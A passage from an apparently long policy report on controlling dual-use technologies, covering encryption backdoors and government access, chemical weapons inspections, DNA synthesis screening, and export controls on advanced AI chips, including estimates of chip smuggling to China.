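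The scheme could endanger people other than the NSA's targets, even if only the NSA knew the original *d*. Juniper Networks sold firewalls that used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own choice of *Q*. In 2012 an intruder got into the company's code and replaced that *Q* with a different one, which would have let anyone who knew the matching *d* decrypt customers' private traffic. The intruder needed to change little more than one number, because the generator's design already made such decryption possible. Juniper didn't announce that it had discovered the change until December 2015.

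The affair also made people suspicious of the NSA's other work. The elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 help secure much of the web, as the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains. Their parameters come from "seeds", long numbers that the NSA supplied without explaining their origin. If the agency had secretly known that certain curves were weak, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly generated the seeds in 1997, recalled making them from a joke phrase but couldn't remember the wording.

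In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that one of its internal AI models had worked out the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, not from the joke phrase. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026). The finding makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible. The NSA's sabotage of one standard had led people to distrust another that was probably sound.

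Access doesn't always do as much damage as it did at Juniper. By default, Apple keeps the keys to data stored in iCloud in its own data centres, so it can help customers who lose their passwords and hand over data when a court orders it to. The data is less safe than if only the customer had the keys, because a thief or a corrupt employee might get at them. Most customers seem content with this. The hard question is whether a government may stop people from choosing something safer.

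### How police work around encryption

Police have ways to investigate people who use encryption that don't weaken it for everyone. They can ask a service provider who contacted whom and when, which encryption often doesn't hide, and get backups that the provider can read. They can also break into a seized phone. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California, but dropped the case after paying an outside company to get in.

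Police have had their greatest successes against phone networks that sold mainly to criminals. EncroChat charged about £1,500 for six months' use of a modified phone and had about 60,000 users. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into the network and planted software that copied messages from the phones before they were encrypted. By 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted more than 6,500 arrests. The FBI secretly ran its own phone network, ANOM, which sold about 12,000 devices. Police in several countries arrested more than 800 people when the FBI revealed the operation in 2021.

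These cases count against the prediction by Schneier and colleagues that clever criminals would switch to something safer, because many paid a lot to switch and ended up with something less secure. But the networks were unusually easy targets, for two reasons that don't apply to encryption in general. Few honest people would pay so much for such a phone, so the police could treat most users as suspects, and all the messages went through one company's system. A criminal who uses the same free messaging app as everyone else is much harder to single out.

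### Britain's order to Apple

The British government is trying to stop Apple from giving up its existing access to customers' data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can send a company a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to maintain its ability to help with investigations. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection removes that ability for most iCloud data, including backups and photos, by keeping the encryption keys only on the customer's own devices.

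Apple withdrew the option from new British customers in February 2025, after receiving a notice. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had not set a deadline by November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* that the government later narrowed its demand to users in Britain, and that Apple went back to court.

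For almost two years the British government refused to say whether it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that it had. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges rejected the claim that confirming the notice would harm national security. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and plan to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

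The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that the online world is no different. It also argues that elected governments and independent judges should make decisions about public safety, rather than the boards of technology companies. The second point is good, and supports condition (a). The comparison with a house is weaker, because police with a warrant can break down one suspect's door, but no law requires builders to fit every front door with a lock that the police can open. Apple is asking the tribunal whether the Act even allows the government to regulate the security features a company offers.

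The notice has had an effect because a few large companies decide how most people's phones and backups work. This gives governments a partial chokepoint, but not over the people they worry about most, because a careful criminal in Britain can still encrypt files with another program before uploading them. In 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, argued that criminals wouldn't simply change services once they knew police had access. That may be true of many, since switching takes effort and their contacts have to switch too.

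### Scanning messages in the European Union

The European Union has been arguing about a different kind of access since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have required services to scan encrypted messages. Many services already scan unencrypted messages by computing a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each image and comparing it with the hashes of known abuse images.

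A company can't scan end-to-end encrypted messages on its own servers, because only the sender and the recipient have the keys. It would have to scan them on the user's phone before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. The encryption would be as strong as before, but the phone would check its owner's messages on someone else's behalf, much like Doctorow's computer with spyware. In *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), 594 scientists argue that client-side scanning would fundamentally undermine the protection that encryption offers. They also say that common methods of matching images are much less precise and secure than their makers originally claimed.

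Child protection groups and police point to the harm of doing nothing. Before a temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026, Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Europol's director was gravely concerned. In July the EU passed a replacement that runs until April 2028. In its text, *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the European Union credit voluntary scanning with helping to identify and rescue victims, but accept that it interferes with every user's privacy.

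The replacement excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, as CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude them from the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), but they still disagree about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and adults who approach children. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific suspects, and to require approval in advance. The next round of talks, which Ireland is chairing for the member states, is due on 8 December. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images from the internet, has told the Irish government that children are at risk until there is a deal, according to O'Keeffe (2026),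 *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*.

If the exclusion survives, companies will be able to scan only messages they can already read. No one will have to weaken encryption, but offenders will have a reason to move to encrypted apps. The European Commission still wants police to have access to encrypted data, and has asked experts to identify technical ways to provide it lawfully without harming security. The Commission's plan doesn't indicate that it will propose a law requiring companies to break encryption, according to *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

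### Encryption on the four conditions

Encryption mostly meets condition (a), that someone other than the safety engineers sets the rules on use, because export officials, legislators and courts have made most of those rules. Dual_EC_DRBG is the exception, because the NSA seems to have used its role in writing a safety standard to make interception easier. The NSA is responsible for both protecting American communications and intercepting foreign ones.

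Control of encryption most clearly fails condition (b), that the rules take effect without a redesign. The 40-bit limit made companies produce weaker versions of their software, Clipper required a special chip, and Apple had to remove a security feature to satisfy the British notice. Search warrants and the infiltration of EncroChat didn't require anyone to redesign a product that the public uses, and they have led to more arrests than Clipper did.

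Nobody can say with confidence whether condition (c) holds, because nobody can count the crimes that people plan in messages the police can't read. The export limits probably delayed the use of strong encryption by some criminals and foreign governments, but they delayed it for everyone else too. Strong encryption is now standard on ordinary phones, including those that criminals buy.

Legitimate use, the subject of condition (d), is thriving, but largely because governments gave up their strictest controls. While the 40-bit limit lasted, the encryption that American software companies could sell abroad was often weak enough for a graduate student with access to a computer lab to break.

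## Chemicals and synthetic DNA, general materials with partial chokepoints

Unlike encryption software, which anyone can copy for free, chemicals and synthetic DNA are materials that most people have to buy from a supplier, who can ask questions or refuse. A single chemical can also have very different uses. Phosgene gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. These materials are therefore the closest match for the table's empty cell, a general technology with a chokepoint.

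### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans chemical weapons completely. Article II treats all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the type and quantity of the chemical suit the purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general purpose criterion*. The negotiators couldn't rely on a list of banned chemicals, because industry needs many of them and chemists keep inventing others.

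The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for purposes such as industry, farming, medicine and research. A waterworks may keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a town. The Convention's ban also covers chemicals that aren't on its lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the agent was unlisted, but using it was still illegal. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

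An inspector can't see a purpose, so the Convention also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them:

| Schedule | Civilian use | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Sarin, mustard gas | Each country may hold at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Some, in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can also become mustard gas | Plants above a threshold declare their output and accept inspection; members may not trade with non-members |
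| 3 | Large-scale industry | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare output above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspection above 200 tonnes |

Companies also have to declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, because those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones. Companies report to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants to check that they match their declarations.

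The OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 of these industrial inspections. About 5,000 sites are open to inspection, and before the Covid pandemic the OPCW visited 241 a year, so visiting every site once would take about 20 years. It inspects the riskiest plants more often, so ordinary ones go longer between visits. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection", a visit at short notice to any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

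### Destroyed stockpiles and later attacks

Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes. Members had ten years to destroy their weapons, with one possible extension, and had to pay for both the destruction and the OPCW's checks on it, according to *Information About the Convention*, a guide from India's national authority, NACWC. Albania, South Korea and India had finished by 2009. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after its final deadline.

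Those two countries had owned more than 90 per cent of the total, and both had begun to lose interest in chemical weapons before the Convention existed. In the 1980s Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production. The Convention made these decisions harder to reverse and let outsiders check that the weapons were gone, but neither government was giving up something it badly wanted.

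Syria was a harder test. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, President Assad's government joined the Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships took the most dangerous of them away for destruction. But Syria hadn't declared everything. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible.

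Syrian forces also used chlorine, which is on none of the three schedules because waterworks need it. The OPCW concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Inspectors had exposed gaps in Syria's declaration for years, and members eventually suspended Syria's voting rights, but the OPCW couldn't search the country by force. It gained much better access only after Assad fell in December 2024. At that point, it suspected that more than 100 sites might still hold something relevant to chemical weapons.

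Small quantities are also hard to control. The Salisbury attack, which Britain blamed on Russian military intelligence, came five months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of 40,000 tonnes. An assassin needs very little nerve agent, so destroying the stockpile did not prevent the attack. The OPCW warns in *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* that people could also make weapons in small laboratories or even at home.

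### Why the chemical industry cooperated

Chemical companies helped negotiators work out the inspection rules, hosted practice inspections and lobbied the US Senate to approve the Convention. They didn't want the public to associate them with nerve gas. They also stood to gain commercially, because the Convention's preamble includes free trade in chemicals among its aims, and its trade bans meant that companies in countries that stayed out would lose customers. Without the industry's help, the OPCW would have had to look for suspicious plants among thousands whose owners didn't want to cooperate.

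A strong norm against chemical weapons helped too. Most countries had accepted a ban on using them long before the Convention, in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. But the norm didn't stop Iraq from killing thousands of Iranians and Kurds with chemical weapons in the 1980s, and other governments did little in response. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients legally from Western companies, which led exporting countries to form the Australia Group in 1985. The group extended its controls to pathogens only later. The norm made suppliers willing to refuse suspicious customers, but they still needed to be told which sales to refuse.

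### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol also covers biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, defines a weapon by its purpose. It lets members keep germs and toxins for peaceful or protective work but not for weapons. The main difference between the two conventions is that the biological one has no standing inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW.

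The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the authority to inspect the plant. Russia admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

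Members spent several years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets, the problem Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. Harris adds that American biotechnology and drug companies opposed on-site inspections. They had more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals, since an inspector might learn how to make a valuable drug from a sample or a few notes.

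Biology is also harder to inspect than nuclear technology because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from one vial, whereas plutonium doesn't multiply. Inspectors therefore can't rely on records of how much biological material a country has. They would have to judge what its scientists intend to do with it, which is difficult because the equipment for growing a weapon may look much like the equipment for growing a vaccine.

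Inspections don't explain the whole difference between the two treaties, because Syria cheated under the one that has them. But inspectors found many of the gaps in Syria's declaration within a few years, whereas the Soviet programme lasted about two decades under the treaty without them.

### Accidents and misuse in the same laboratory

Safety and security overlap more in biology than in nuclear technology, where Harris found a firm division between safety rules and the rules against weapons. *Biosafety* protects people from germs that escape by accident, and *biosecurity* guards against the theft or misuse of germs. Laboratories often use the same measures for both, such as locked freezers, a record of every sample and a list of trained staff.

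Some definitions of the problem also combine safety and security. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) describes a proposal to oversee any well-meant biological research that could cause harm through accident or malice. The US executive order of May 2025 that called for new rules on synthetic DNA is titled "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have to submit both a safety plan and a security plan to a single federal programme.

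This saves work, but safety and security can conflict. A biosafety officer wants a sign on the door that tells firefighters what is inside, and a security officer may not want to reveal it. Good safety practice also does little to stop trusted staff from misusing the materials they work with. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

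### How suppliers screen DNA orders

DNA is a long molecule made of four kinds of unit, whose order, called the sequence, carries the instructions for a living thing. Researchers can send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Scientists use this synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and better crops. But in 2002 a team used it to make live poliovirus. This prompted private organisations to start working on safeguards, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

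In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a flat in London. The fragment was harmless by itself, but the story drew attention to how little checking suppliers did. Five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to screen orders, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

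Suppliers of synthetic DNA use software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the sequence. Suppliers need this second check because many dangerous-looking orders are legitimate. A vaccine laboratory may need part of a deadly virus, and refusing its order would only delay the vaccine.

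AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that consortium members have most of the world's capacity for making genes. Several screening programs are also free. But there are many small suppliers, too. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only 69 of which had screening that outsiders could identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the companies they used.

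These figures describe different things. Most honest customers probably buy from a company that screens, but someone with bad intentions needs only one that doesn't. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a plan from the think tank Institute for Progress, still calls synthetic DNA the best available chokepoint against engineered pandemics, partly because few companies can make complex genes. It estimates that screening would meaningfully reduce the risk once about 80 per cent of suppliers did it, provided that outsiders couldn't tell which ones. Someone choosing blindly would then have a four in five chance of picking a company that might report them. The estimate also depends on the screening working, and Zakaria and colleagues report that suppliers, including members of the consortium, have failed tests of theirs.

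### Voluntary and binding rules

For most of this period screening was voluntary everywhere. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe how governments have started to change that:

| Place | Rule | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers | Binding, in full force from October 2027 |
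| European Union | All sellers would have to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue | Proposed in December 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | All suppliers would have to screen | Bill stalled |
| China | No national rule, though some large suppliers belong to the consortium | Voluntary |

The United States first made DNA screening a condition of research grants in 2024. On 5 November 2026 it replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible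 for new funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't bind buyers who use private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market. Many suppliers support this, because a company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a law covering the American market could affect roughly half of the world's orders, since foreign companies would have to screen to serve American customers.

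That is a good way to spread a standard among companies that want to grow, but it has less effect on small suppliers with no American customers, the kind someone avoiding scrutiny would look for. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that costly rules could protect large companies from new competitors, and that AI design tools could make screening against fixed lists obsolete.

### Benchtop synthesisers

A benchtop synthesiser lets researchers make DNA in their own laboratory instead of waiting for a delivery, but after the sale no supplier sees what they make. The chokepoint therefore moves from thousands of separate DNA orders to the single purchase of the machine.

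The American policy tries to restore the check by requiring new machines to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. The European proposal would also require manufacturers to build in screening. Built-in screening resembles Doctorow's computer with spyware, but it may be easier to defend, since few people own a synthesiser and most of them work in institutions that already accept safety inspections.

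Machines that laboratories already own are a bigger difficulty. In a *Science* report that 王 (2026) summarises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money to carry it out. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for a foundation that funds work on screening, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines. They also accept that screening as a whole may become less dependable than they once hoped.

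### A chokepoint on part of a technology

The four conditions give different results for chemicals, DNA by post and DNA from a benchtop machine:

| Condition | Chemicals | DNA from a supplier | DNA from a benchtop machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Someone other than the safety engineers sets the rules on use | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| (b) The rules don't require a redesign | Yes | Yes | No |
| (c) Misuse falls or stays low | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
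| (d) Legitimate use survives | Yes | Yes | Too early to tell |

DNA suppliers are rated only "partly" on condition (a) because they wrote the first screening rules themselves and still write them in much of the world. Their record on (c) is unknown because no attack with synthetic DNA is known, either before screening began or since. Screening may have prevented attacks, but there may also be very few people with both the skill and the wish to carry one out.

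We can't tell from chemicals whether a chokepoint is enough to control a technology with many uses, because the result depends on the chemical. Control has worked best on Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, which almost nobody needs, and worst on chlorine, which is essential to every city. The chemical industry as a whole has an extremely wide range of uses, but the Convention puts its tightest limits on a small part of the industry with a narrow range. Sarin is also far deadlier than chlorine, so governments had more reason to try to control it.

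DNA synthesis is general too, but customers have to specify the exact sequence they want, so a supplier can refuse one sequence and still fill other orders. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers sell the machine before the buyer has chosen a sequence, much as chip suppliers sell chips before the buyer has decided what to compute. They can ask who the buyer is, but they can't find out what the buyer makes unless they build that check into the machine.

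## Advanced chips as a control point for AI

Very few companies can make the specialised chips that leading AI models need. Anyone who wants to build such a model has to buy or rent these scarce chips, just as a country that wants a nuclear bomb has to obtain fissile material. But the same chips can train a model for almost any purpose, so they come closer than chemicals or DNA to filling the empty cell for a general technology with a chokepoint.

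### The case for controlling compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties make it practical to govern AI through compute:

- **Detectability.** A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that may cover several football fields and uses a great deal of power and cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
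- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each one performs per second.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** Several steps in making the chips depend on one or two companies.

Data, algorithms and skilled staff also go into an AI model, but Sastry and colleagues rate only compute highly on all four properties. They also explain why rules on finished models wouldn't be enough. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, while a large training run is much harder to hide. Criminals or foreign governments who had stolen the model could also ignore the rules.

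*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, proposes an international agreement that relies on control over advanced chips. The United States and its allies would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI with other members, and deny chips and cloud computing to countries that refused to comply. O'Keefe compares the threat of being cut off with the role of highly enriched uranium in nuclear agreements.

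Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, and even trusted buyers would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. That is good evidence that more compute makes a better model, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models.

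### From lithography machines to data centres

The supply chain has five main steps:

1. **Lithography.** The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop.
2. **Fabrication.** TSMC in Taiwan made about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips in 2024, according to O'Keefe. Its only major competitors were Samsung and Intel.
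3. **Design.** Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but TSMC makes those too.
4. **Assembly.** Companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the chips into servers and sell them around the world.
5. **Data centres.** AI companies use their own data centres or rent compute from cloud providers, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest.

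The supply chain for advanced chips is easiest to control at its start. To control lithography machines, a government has to deal with one company, but to control servers it has to track buyers and resellers in dozens of countries.

Controls on AI chips can also leave most computers unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. This partly answers Doctorow's objection to regulating computers, since monitoring data centres doesn't require spyware on laptops. That answer may no longer hold if people learn to train powerful models on gaming hardware.

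### Chips and fissile material compared

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity** | Hard to make, but many countries could now build centrifuges | One company makes the key machines and another makes most of the chips |
| **Detectability** | Emits radiation, but a centrifuge plant can be small | Easy to hide in a shipment, but a large data centre is conspicuous |
| **Shelf life** | Thousands of years or more | A few years before newer chips far outperform them |
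| **Civilian uses** | Few | Almost any kind of computing |
| **Does possession signal intent?** | Often | Rarely |

Advanced chips are currently scarcer than nuclear-related goods. Sastry and colleagues note that each item on the main international list of such goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. But Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that ordinary industry can catch up. Export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip supply chain.

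Chips soon go out of date, which helps regulators because a country that loses its supply falls further behind each year. A stolen chip also loses its usefulness much faster than stolen plutonium, which remains dangerous for millennia. But regulators have to enforce controls continuously, because each new generation of chips creates a new stock to track. Old chips also remain somewhat useful, since better algorithms let people do more with them.

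AI chips and highly enriched uranium differ most in how they are used. A country with no nuclear navy or research reactors has little innocent need for highly enriched uranium, so having it is suspicious, whereas a country with 50,000 AI chips may want them for something as ordinary as improving a translation service.

Nuclear safeguards rely on material accounting, which has no equivalent in computing. Diverted uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a forbidden training run doesn't use up or remove any chips, so counting them wouldn't reveal it. An inspector would need records of what the chips had calculated.

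Sastry and colleagues themselves point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. In this version of the analogy, the product to worry about is the trained model. Copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas making a second bomb takes more uranium.

### Who has the chips and what they do with them

Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips in a data centre to train a model that finds tumours in scans. The next month, it uses the same chips to train a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus to spread. The two runs may even use the same amount of electricity. A government that controls the supply of chips can decide whether the company gets them, but not which model the company trains.

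Sastry and colleagues explain that export rules have to focus on who gets the chips because governments can't reliably monitor what people do with them afterwards. This approach is crude, since a ban on sales to a whole country also affects its hospitals and universities.

Renting out compute gives the supplier more control than selling chips, just as selling DNA by post gives more control than selling benchtop synthesisers. A cloud provider knows who the customer is, how many chips they are using and how those chips are connected, and can cut off their access at any time. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could make access to very large amounts of compute conditional on an audit of the customer's model. But a cloud provider that respects its customers' privacy can't read their data, so it usually has to rely on what they say they are training.

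Chip designers could build some restrictions into the hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that connect only to other approved chips, or that need permission to switch from running models to training them. These restrictions could prevent a large unauthorised training run, but they would apply equally to the tumour model and the virus model.

### US export rules and their reversals

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by making weaker versions for export, as Netscape had done with its 40-bit browser. These chips, the A800 and H800, exchanged data more slowly than the chips Americans could buy, but were still good at calculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came close to the best American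 models of late 2024. The government had banned sales of both chips to China in October 2023, and Nvidia had then designed a slower one called the H20.

The policy has since changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule, which covers chip exports to the whole world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell H20s to China |
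| May 2025 | It drops the diffusion rule just before companies have to comply |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, but China then restricts imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut |
| November 2026 | New rules restrict remote access to advanced chips |

The diffusion rule was the closest the United States has come to a worldwide system of chip controls. It divided countries into three groups and left a small set of close allies almost unrestricted (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and most of the rest faced limits on how much they could import. The rule also covered the weights of advanced models.

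Until recently, a Chinese company could usually rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't legally import. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the November rules aim to stop this. PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the rules also add restrictions on overseas data centres to counter smuggling.

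Congress may soon go further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. By July, the bill's sponsor had got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Another bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. ASML, which makes such equipment, expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

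Nuclear safeguards have kept the same basic bargain for more than fifty years, while the rules on a single chip, the H20, changed twice in four months. These frequent changes give Chinese buyers a reason to stockpile chips while they can, and make the effects of the rules hard to measure because few rules have lasted long enough to study.

### How many chips reach China anyway

Smugglers typically buy chips through shell companies in other countries and send them on to China, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates how much computing power had reached China this way by the end of 2025. It uses H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. The researchers made two separate estimates:

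- **Chips leaving legal channels.** They collected cases from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They adjusted this down because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and up because much smuggling goes undetected. Their median was 530,000.
- **Chips for sale in China.** They multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips that each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass this market. Their median was 700,000.

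The combined estimate of smuggled chips has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. By Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of its total at the median estimate and more than half at the top of the range.

The first estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that journalists and investigators find about a quarter of it, partly because research on tax evasion gives a similar figure. Chip smugglers could easily be better or worse at hiding than tax evaders. The two estimates also rely on some of the same news reports, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

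The largest cases are also unproven. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, but their indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of that to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked the company's data centres. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports that US officials began examining the company in 2024 and that no charges are public. The affair has renewed the argument over whether the United States is doing enough to keep advanced chips out of China, according to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026).

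An earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, nearly agrees with Epoch AI's for 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips for that year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch AI's median is 169,000. Epoch AI's overall estimate, which measures computing power rather than the number of chips, looks much higher mostly because it includes 2025, when Epoch AI thinks smuggling grew and about half the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwells.

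CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. They partly blame weak enforcement. Smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than double what the responsible US agency spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

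China's own chips are a partial substitute. Huawei designs the best-known ones, and the Chinese company SMIC makes many of them without ASML's most advanced machines. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. CNAS counts 22 notable models as developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

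The controls have leaked badly, but they have probably had an effect. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China's 1.9 million would be less than a tenth of that, a small share for the world's second-largest economy. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise China's share, and China's own restrictions on H20 imports have lowered it. Chinese developers have still built very large models, such as Kimi K3, despite the shortage.

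### Tracking chips after the sale

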